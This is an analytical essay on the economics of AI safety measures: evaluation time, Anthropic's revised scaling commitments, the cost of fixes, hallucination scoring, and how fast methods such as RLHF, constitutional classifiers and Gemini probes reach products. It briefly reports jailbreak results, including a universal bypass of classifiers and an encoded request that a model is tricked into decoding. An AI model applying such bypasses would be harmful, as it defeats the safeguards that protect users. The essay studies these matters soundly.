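Most of these periods are short, but they have not steadily shortened. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. GPT-4o had the longest period, but its testers were individual experts who saw several unfinished versions, which differs from one organisation testing a nearly finished model. Many companies also give outsiders access without reporting how long it lasted.

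The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations of severe risks. Among the recent models, only GPT-5 came close. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release, and worked on it for three weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

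A delay of 20 working days costs a company money if it earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, because the delay takes up about 15% of that period. Short tests are therefore consistent with the racing explanation, but a company with no rivals might also hurry to start earning, and a small update may need less testing than a new system.

Testers complain that they get too little time and access. Some now get days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and they often share a single connection with a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has suggested running outside tests during training. That would give testers more time without delaying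 the launch, so a company that wanted more scrutiny would not have to fall behind its competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the promise with published safety goals and a commitment to grade itself against them.

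Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the behaviour of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

The change is among the best evidence for racing, because a company gave up a burdensome promise and named its competitors as the reason. But Kaplan had a motive to give that explanation, since blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that the company wanted the revenue. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion between the promise and its removal, but concedes that this doesn't prove a connection. It wasn't the first such change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*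 reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model in a higher risk class without first defining the next class in the detail it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the classes worked.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if all developers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Amodei argued for a slowdown again in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace across the industry, and cooperate internationally. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined his call, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*.

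Anthropic committed on its own to outside evaluators but not to a slower pace, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two-company example would lead us to expect this choice, because a company that accepts evaluators alone loses little of its lead, while one that slows down alone could lose customers.

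A less generous reading is that leading companies have much to gain from a slowdown, because it would make them harder to catch. Calling for one also requires no sacrifice until others agree. If they accepted a rule with inspections and penalties when they were behind, that would be better evidence of their sincerity.

In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and that it could not guarantee that the rest of the industry would adopt similar measures. It also warned that as AI does more of its research, its models might improve faster than it can test and protect them. According to Mowshowitz, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. He also partly attributes its slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared poorly with others, which suggests that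 falling behind costs money quickly.

These warnings show what Anthropic's managers and lawyers considered worth disclosing, not how often the company has skipped a fix. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies routinely list everything that could go wrong before they sell shares (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). As evidence on the other side, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

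### When customers pay for the fix

In every mechanism so far, a company loses something by adopting a fix, but a fix can also attract customers. In 2025 Amodei argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and its prospectus therefore presents safety as both a selling point and a possible handicap. It can be both because customers may pay for some safety work and ignore the rest.

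Spending patterns give some support to Amodei's claim. Vercel, which runs a platform for software developers, reported that freely downloadable models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Customers pay much more for Claude than for the cheapest model available, but the figures don't show whether they are paying for dependability or for ability.

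A safer product can also succeed commercially. For a March 2026 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks, and Claude was one of only two that consistently refused. Anthropic still grew rapidly that year, so such refusals didn't ruin its business, although few paying customers want help with an attack.

Anthropic has also accepted an avoidable loss. It refused to make its models available for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic's refusal was a limit on use, not a technical fix, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always choose revenue.

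The founders' control of Anthropic makes such choices easier. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote out managers who adopt an expensive fix. They can still refuse to buy more shares, which matters because the company has so many chips to pay for. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act as a safety body.

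Companies have the least reason to resist a method that also improves the product. For example, developers trained their models on human feedback without a law or an agreement between rivals requiring it. Abstention, where a model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, is harder to sell. A hospital may pay more for it, but someone asking a casual question may switch to a model that always gives an answer.

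## What does a fix cost once it runs in a product?

A company that adopts a fix goes on paying for it after the research is over. The fix may use extra compute on every request, make users wait, refuse harmless requests, make some answers worse, and drive away customers who dislike the change. These five costs make up the alignment tax, and a company can add them up for a year:

Yearly cost = hB + N(dT + rV + qE) + ℓM

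B is the yearly inference bill, and h is the share by which the fix raises it. N is the number of requests. The fix delays each request by d seconds, and each second costs the company T. It also causes the model to wrongly refuse a share r of the requests, at a loss of V each, and makes a share q of the answers worse, at a loss of E each. M is the company's yearly earnings from customers after paying for inference, and ℓ is the share of M that the company loses when customers leave.

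Suppose a service pays $1 billion a year for inference, answers 50 billion requests and takes in $2 billion. It adopts a fix with these invented effects:

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 10% on the inference bill | $100 million |
| Delay | 0.2 seconds per request, at 0.1 cent a second | $10 million |
| Wrongly refused requests | 0.2% of requests, at 10 cents each | $10 million |
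| Lost capability | 0.5% of answers get worse, at 4 cents each | $10 million |
| Lost use | 1% of customers leave | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$140 million** |

Compute is the largest item here, and a program that monitors a model's written reasoning would add to it. But the total depends heavily on how customers react. If 20% of them left instead of 1%, the cost of losing them would rise to $200 million and exceed all the other items combined. The company should also subtract what the fix saves, such as refunds and repeated requests, and add the one-off cost of engineering.

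### Why models guess

Developers can train the model itself to say "I don't know", so abstention needs no separate program. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so rarely abstain. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their explanation begins with pre-training. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns it from examples. The birthday of a little-known person follows no pattern, and a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one. To make this precise, the paper imagines a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and the model sorts them by how probable it finds each one. Roughly, the paper proves that

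rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the sorting test

This holds for a base model whose probabilities match its training text overall, when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Each person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. For facts like these, the paper derives a simpler estimate from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

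In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring hallucinations down to zero. For example, a model that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and responded "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. He and his co-authors think hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way.

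They propose deducting points for errors. The instructions would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is only 1 point. The same model's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

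Several exams already deduct points for errors, including university entrance exams in India. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold and build it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues doubt that another hallucination test would help much while other benchmarks still reward guesses. A stated threshold also lets the same model guess more freely in a pub quiz than on a medical question.

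OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to its figures:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
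| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

For every 100 questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer right answers than the older o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. An accuracy leaderboard would still rank o4-mini higher. If the newer model's greater caution alone explained the difference, abstaining more often would have reduced capability very little. But the two models differ in other ways too, and the newer one was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

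### Would users leave a chatbot that abstains?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's proposal would ruin a consumer chatbot. People are used to getting a confident answer to almost any question, he wrote, and would soon leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He also thought that estimating uncertainty would cost too much, because the model must consider several possible answers to each question. In terms of the formula, he expected both ℓ and h to be large. He thought the cost more acceptable where errors are very expensive, as in running critical business operations.

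Xing based the 30% on the paper's analysis of uncertainty in training data, but the paper's main text contains no such estimate. The closest figure is the 20% in the birthday example, a hypothetical error rate for a base model on one kind of fact. That rate is a poor guide to how often a finished chatbot should abstain, since people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails, explain ideas and fix code. How often a model abstains also depends on the threshold, which the developer can lower if users become impatient.

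Instead of saying "I don't know", a model can hedge, leave out uncertain details or ask the user a question, as Kalai and colleagues mention. A model that can't reliably give someone's exact birthday may still be able to say correctly that it is in autumn. A chatbot with web access can look up the date, so the company pays for more compute instead of risking the loss of customers. If 5% of the example service's requests needed a search that tripled their cost, the inference bill would rise by 10%, or $100 million. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, though, because a search can fail.

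Existing research on users measures their trust and judgement, not whether they keep using a product. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review studies in which people relied too much on confident wrong answers and changed how much they relied on a model when it expressed uncertainty. They also cite an analysis of app-store reviews in which users complained about invented content, missing sources and confident errors. Wrong answers annoy customers too, so Xing's argument holds only if more users leave over abstentions than would have left over errors.

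Müller and colleagues also had 193 people question chatbots in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to +1, the participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34 on average and honest presentation at 0.09. They were apparently more bothered by how the chatbots presented their answers than by the errors. The researchers didn't check the answers, and a supervised study can't show what paying customers would do. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for data on what customers do, partly because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

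Sales figures are only weak evidence. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, a month before Xing's article appeared. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark for factual errors that November, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly in 2026, so a relatively cautious model evidently didn't prevent growth. But many of its customers are businesses that use Claude for programming, and they may react differently to a cautious model than someone asking a casual question would.

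Xing's prediction about users is plausible but untested. Developers are well placed to test it by giving a random tenth of their users a more cautious version of their chatbot and counting how many cancel over the next few months. A published result would be stronger evidence than any of the above.

### Ten answers to check one

Xing's objection about compute is easier to test, because it depends on the method. One well-known method is semantic entropy, the comparison of repeated answers that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count as the same answer. It then calculates

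H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If nine out of ten answers give the year 1912 and one gives 1915, H is 0.33. If the ten answers are split evenly between five different years, H is 1.61, and the program would warn the user or have the model abstain.

Sampling ten extra answers to every request would be as unaffordable for the example service as Xing feared. It would cost about $10 billion a year, or five times the service's revenue. Comparing the answers would take more compute, since ten answers make 45 pairs. The service could reduce the bill by processing each question once and reusing that work for every answer, but probably not by enough to make sampling affordable. If it generated the answers one after another, users would also wait about ten times as long.

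However, a company does not need to check every request. A request to shorten an email rarely needs a check for invented facts. If the service took ten extra samples for only 5% of its requests, the bill would rise by 50%, or $500 million. With three extra samples, it would rise by 15%, or $150 million. These are large amounts, but a company that sells legal or medical answers might be able to recover them by charging higher prices.

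The developer would also be paying for an imperfect check. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, and Müller and colleagues note that methods based on inconsistency miss such errors entirely. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) add that detection based on uncertainty depends heavily on the threshold the developer sets. A low threshold produces many false alarms, and a high one lets more errors through.

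Training a model to abstain avoids most of this expense, because the model writes only one answer, and "I don't know" is short. OpenAI argues that a model needs much less computation to recognise that it doesn't know an answer than to know the answer. For instance, a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori. Extra reasoning may still help in harder cases. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and suggested that the reasoning models might use their extra reasoning to notice when they didn't know. Xing is right about the cost of repeated sampling, but his objection applies much less to models trained to abstain.

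### Tests that penalise wrong answers

The benchmark on which Anthropic's models did so well in November 2025 was AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Models answer without searching the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

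100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the scoring uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and a confidence threshold of 0.5, although the instructions don't state the threshold. A model that always abstained would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models at launch. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

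Artificial Analysis also publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% and the highest accuracy at the time, 57%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions.

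The same arithmetic gives the full breakdown for other models. The score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate are enough to work out the rest:

| Model | Date of scores | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
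| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Apr 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Nov 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Nov 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The words in brackets are the models' reasoning settings. The November 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

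Scores have still risen quickly. When the benchmark launched, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April 2026, with a score of 33, and GPT-6 Astra first in September, with 44. Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 54 on the revised test.

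Part of this rise came from models answering more questions correctly, and part from models declining to answer more often. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than any other model, but when it can't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers than Fable but far fewer wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is probably much safer for anyone who acts on the answers without checking them.

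Google's models also show how fast a developer can change this behaviour. The Decoder's figures imply that when Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than 80% of the time. About a year later, the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon was 11%. The questions had changed, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. Carbon abstained or gave only a partial answer on more than a third of the questions, above Xing's 30%. But these were expert questions and Carbon had no web access, so users of the product will see far fewer abstentions.

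The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models instead rose for a time, from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5. Scores for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it then fell. Astra scored 44 but was not among the three most accurate models, the lowest of which had an accuracy of 65%, so its hallucination rate can have been no higher than about 60%.

Benchmark designers have only partly adopted the idea of penalising errors. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its general index for ranking models, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted. Yet GPT-5.5 still ranked first overall that April, three points ahead of its rivals, because its results on other tests outweighed its wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Work that leaves the question unanswered presumably gets no credit either, so a model still scores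 no worse for fabricating something than for abstaining. Two widely used benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, were among the nine that Kalai and colleagues criticised for grading answers only as right or wrong.

There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published AA-Omniscience questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. A rising score therefore probably reflects a real change in how models answer, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark caused that change or developers had already planned it.

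### How a costly filter became cheap

The cost data are better for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, because the company published figures for two versions a year apart. The classifiers screen both requests and replies for dangerous content, such as detailed help with chemical or biological weapons. They work from a written "constitution" that describes what to allow and block. In the company's example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the constitution to write many harmless and harmful examples in different languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

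According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype held up against 183 people who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. The company then built a version that needed less compute, partly by basing the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public trial in February 2025, however, one participant found a single approach that got through on all eight test questions.

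The less compute-intensive version increased inference compute by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been close to zero or noticeably larger.

Anthropic published the paper in January 2025 and announced it on 3 February. On 22 May, less than four months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on, even though they had added almost a quarter to the cost of inference in tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the use of the classifiers in Opus 4, the first model the company released under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the cost on Opus 4 may have been different.

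The next version appeared in January 2026. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts its extra compute at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports refusals on 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic measured these costs in December 2025 by running the classifiers in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the example service, with a loss of 10 cents for each refusal, the two versions would cost:

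| | January 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7%, or $237 million | About 1%, or $10 million |
| Refusals | 0.38%, or $19 million | 0.05%, or $2.5 million |
| **Total per year** | **$256 million** | **$12.5 million** |

The yearly cost falls by about 95%. This total leaves out delay, lost capability and lost customers, for which Anthropic gave no comparable figures. It also counts every refusal as a mistake, although some must have been correct.

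Most of the saving probably came from checking only some requests thoroughly. In the new system, a lightweight check covers all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more thorough one. Even the old classifiers would have added only about 1.3% to the inference bill if they had checked 5.5% of requests. The system also uses linear probes, which are very small classifiers that read numbers the model already computes internally, so they add very little to the bill.

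An estimate based on the prototype, or even on the January 2025 version, would have greatly overstated the method's long-term cost. Deployment probably helped to lower that cost, because a company that pays extra for every request has a strong reason to reduce the expense and can test improvements on its own traffic, as Anthropic did. But one example can't prove this, especially since all the figures are the company's own. Anthropic had also made the prototype cheaper before it put the method into any product, so a firm plan to deploy may have been enough incentive.

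Other fixes may not become as cheap. A two-stage filter for weapons questions saves so much because very few people ask them. Far more people ask for facts, so a similar filter against hallucinations would save less. Suppose the example service used one, and 40% of its requests needed a thorough check that cost 24% as much as the answer. The checks would add nearly 10% to its inference bill, or $96 million a year. That is almost ten times the compute cost of the new classifiers, but about a hundredth of the cost of generating ten extra answers to every request.

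## How long do published methods take to reach users?

Anthropic switched on its constitutional classifiers in a product less than four months after announcing them. Judging whether that was unusually fast requires dates for other methods. Four dates describe a method's path:

- First description: researchers publish the idea.
- First convincing test: someone shows that it works, at a bearable cost, on a language model similar to those in products.
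- First disclosed product use: a company says that a public product uses it.
- Default use: at least three of the five developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI apply it for all users.

The deployment lag ends at the first disclosed use of a method, and the diffusion lag ends when the method is used by default. The convincing test matters for assigning blame because a developer has a technical reason to wait until then and needs a different reason to wait any longer.

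Secret use, late publication and the omission of methods that developers never adopted can all distort both lags. Suppose researchers publish ten methods in January 2023, and developers adopt four of them after six months each and never adopt the rest. A study of only the adopted methods would find an average lag of six months, even though the other six had gone unadopted for three years by January 2026. A fair count would include those six and explain why developers passed them over, since some may not work.

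### The Deployment Atlas

No dependable dataset of these dates seems to exist. The closest is the Deployment Atlas, a free database from the website gentic.news that matches 49 AI techniques with products that use them. Its rules, set out in *How the Atlas is built*, are mostly sensible. The site requires evidence from sources such as a product's technical report and does not count guesses based on benchmark results. It measures the lag from the original paper to the product's release or to the product's first appearance in the site's database, whichever is earlier.

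The entries don't always follow these rules. According to the gentic.news page *Constitutional AI*, the method took three years to reach its first commercial product, and Claude 3 went into use on 18 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. It had opened the first Claude to customers a year earlier, three months after publishing the method. The 2026 date is probably when Claude 3 entered the database. The page also gives a deployment date for Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced but never released. It marks all these entries as high confidence.

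The headline figures have similar problems. gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas* lists the fastest deployment as 583 days, for a method of handling longer texts in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Yet the same page dates reinforcement learning from human feedback to March 2022, less than nine months before OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. The "slowest" deployment is a 2017 design that appeared in the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 nine years later. Other products had used that design long before, so the nine years measure how old it was when Kimi K2.6 came out. Similarly, every new Claude model adds another long lag for Constitutional AI, although Anthropic adopted the method only once.

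It is also unclear who checks the data. The Atlas rules describe techniques curated by hand, but gentic.news' *A research lab that runs itself* credits "an engine, not an editorial team". gentic.news' *Transparency & Trust* states that AI systems write the site's articles and publish them without human editing, then states a few lines later that an editor writes, edits or reviews them first. The Atlas also leaves out incremental work such as better filtering of training data, although many everyday mitigations come from such work. Its lag figures are unusable, though its dates for original papers are mostly sound.

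### What developers are known to use

There is no good dataset on how long published methods take to reach users, so the best overviews are two summaries by large groups of experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use adversarial training on almost all of the most advanced models. They write attacks meant to make a model misbehave, such as a dangerous request in an unusual language, and train the model to respond to them safely.

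The report finds that products make little use of interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal computations, or of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule. The reasons it gives are largely technical. Researchers can't yet scale such proofs to large models, and nobody has established that interpretability methods are competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. Even experts can't tell what developers do with some other methods. For example, researchers have built AI tools that help people judge answers to complex tasks, but the public doesn't know how much developers use them in training.

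The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of developers. Its more than 100 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It describes a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, and its summary says that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. The main text says only that "some" incidents were "likely" preventable with established methods such as fine-tuning, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

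Neither statement includes a count. "Many" would be good evidence for the critics' claim that developers leave known fixes unused, but "some, likely" shows only that developers probably leave some unused.

The critics' case is stronger for sexual images made without consent. The Consensus considers the science of preventing them comparatively mature and lists standardisation and adoption among the main obstacles. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to undress people in photographs, but some commercial providers still lack effective safeguards. Several companies have made their models refuse, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for a competitor that also keeps its model on its own servers. Developers of freely downloadable models have a better excuse, because users can remove the safeguards.

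A method can also be widely used without protecting people well. According to the Singapore Consensus, almost all developers monitor their systems, but with varying rigour. Adversarial training is nearly universal, but one competition in 2025 produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. The date when companies adopted a method by default therefore doesn't measure how well they applied it.

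Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and sat on the steering committee of the Consensus, and Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two summaries is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Learning from human feedback

The method behind ChatGPT began with simulated robots and video games. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a program without writing down its goal. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r, so that

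P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%. The first program then practises to earn high scores, while people keep comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, though a backflip is hard to describe in code.

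No chatbot in 2017 could have used this method. OpenAI tried it on its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In September 2020 it published a more convincing test, in which people preferred summaries of online posts by a model trained this way to summaries written by humans. OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3 three months earlier, so by then it had both a product and evidence that the method worked on language.

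In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its API. For the models in the accompanying paper, contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI used the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings to train a reward model, and then applied reinforcement learning.

The last step, turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, took little computing power. OpenAI measured training in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% of GPT-3's total. These figures exclude the wages of about 40 contractors and the cost of failed experiments, but the computing power needed for the final run is very unlikely to have caused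 the delay.

InstructGPT is also evidence for the critics' claim that users would be better off if fixes came first. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). However, human approval is an imperfect goal, and training for it can also teach a model to flatter.

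The deployment lag was 55 months, from June 2017 to January 2022. But OpenAI said at the time that InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year. If the beta counts as deployment, the lag was at most 43 months, and OpenAI began using some form of the method within about seven months of first selling GPT-3.

The lag was longer, at 65 months, if only full reinforcement learning counts. According to an index that OpenAI later published for researchers, the models it made the default in January 2022 were trained to imitate highly rated answers. Full reinforcement learning reached that service with text-davinci-003 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared.

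Other developers followed fairly quickly. Anthropic launched Claude, trained partly on human feedback, in March 2023, and Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in July. By then, three of the five leading developers used the method. That was 73 months after it was first described, but only 18 months after OpenAI made InstructGPT the default. An International AI Safety Report update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) calls the method well established.

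### Training from written rules

Collecting human judgements is slow and requires people to read harmful answers. Anthropic published an alternative, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. It changes how the model itself behaves, unlike the similarly named constitutional classifiers.

In the first stage of training, the model answers harmful requests, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The developer has the model criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it, then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, much as human choices are used in the older method. Anthropic still used human judgements to make the model helpful.

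The method had commercial uses. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* says the method gives more precise control over a model's behaviour with far fewer human labels, so it can save money as well as reduce harm. It also helps with sales. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had worked hard to present Claude to businesses as the safer choice, based partly on this approach.

Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, three months after the method was published. The lag is five months if measured to May, when Anthropic published the principles behind Claude. Partner companies had already been testing Claude privately for several months before the March release. Anthropic was still training Claude from a constitution when it published a new version of that document in January 2026. The fix has lasted three years and several generations of models, which suggests it is more than a patch that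 the next model will make unnecessary, although the training recipe may have changed a good deal in that time.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment also relies on written rules, but the model learns to reason about them before it answers. A model given the relevant safety rules writes a chain of thought and an answer. A second model checks the result against the rules and rejects poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules itself. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge model that can read the rules scores the answers.

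For example, a user may encode a request for advice on avoiding the police, hoping the model will decode and answer it. A model trained this way can decode the message, recognize in its reasoning that the request breaks a rule, and refuse. In OpenAI's tests, o1, which was trained this way, resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o. It also refused fewer harmless requests, although stricter safety training usually increases such refusals.

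OpenAI briefly described the idea on 12 September 2024, the day it released an early version of o1, and published the full paper that December. The method therefore reached users on the day it was first described, three months before the full paper.

### Probes inside Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) confirms that Google uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Probes are classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and need little compute. Google had deployed them by January 2026.

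The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·x_j

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of internal numbers for token j, and w is the set of weights the probe has learned. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or check it more carefully.

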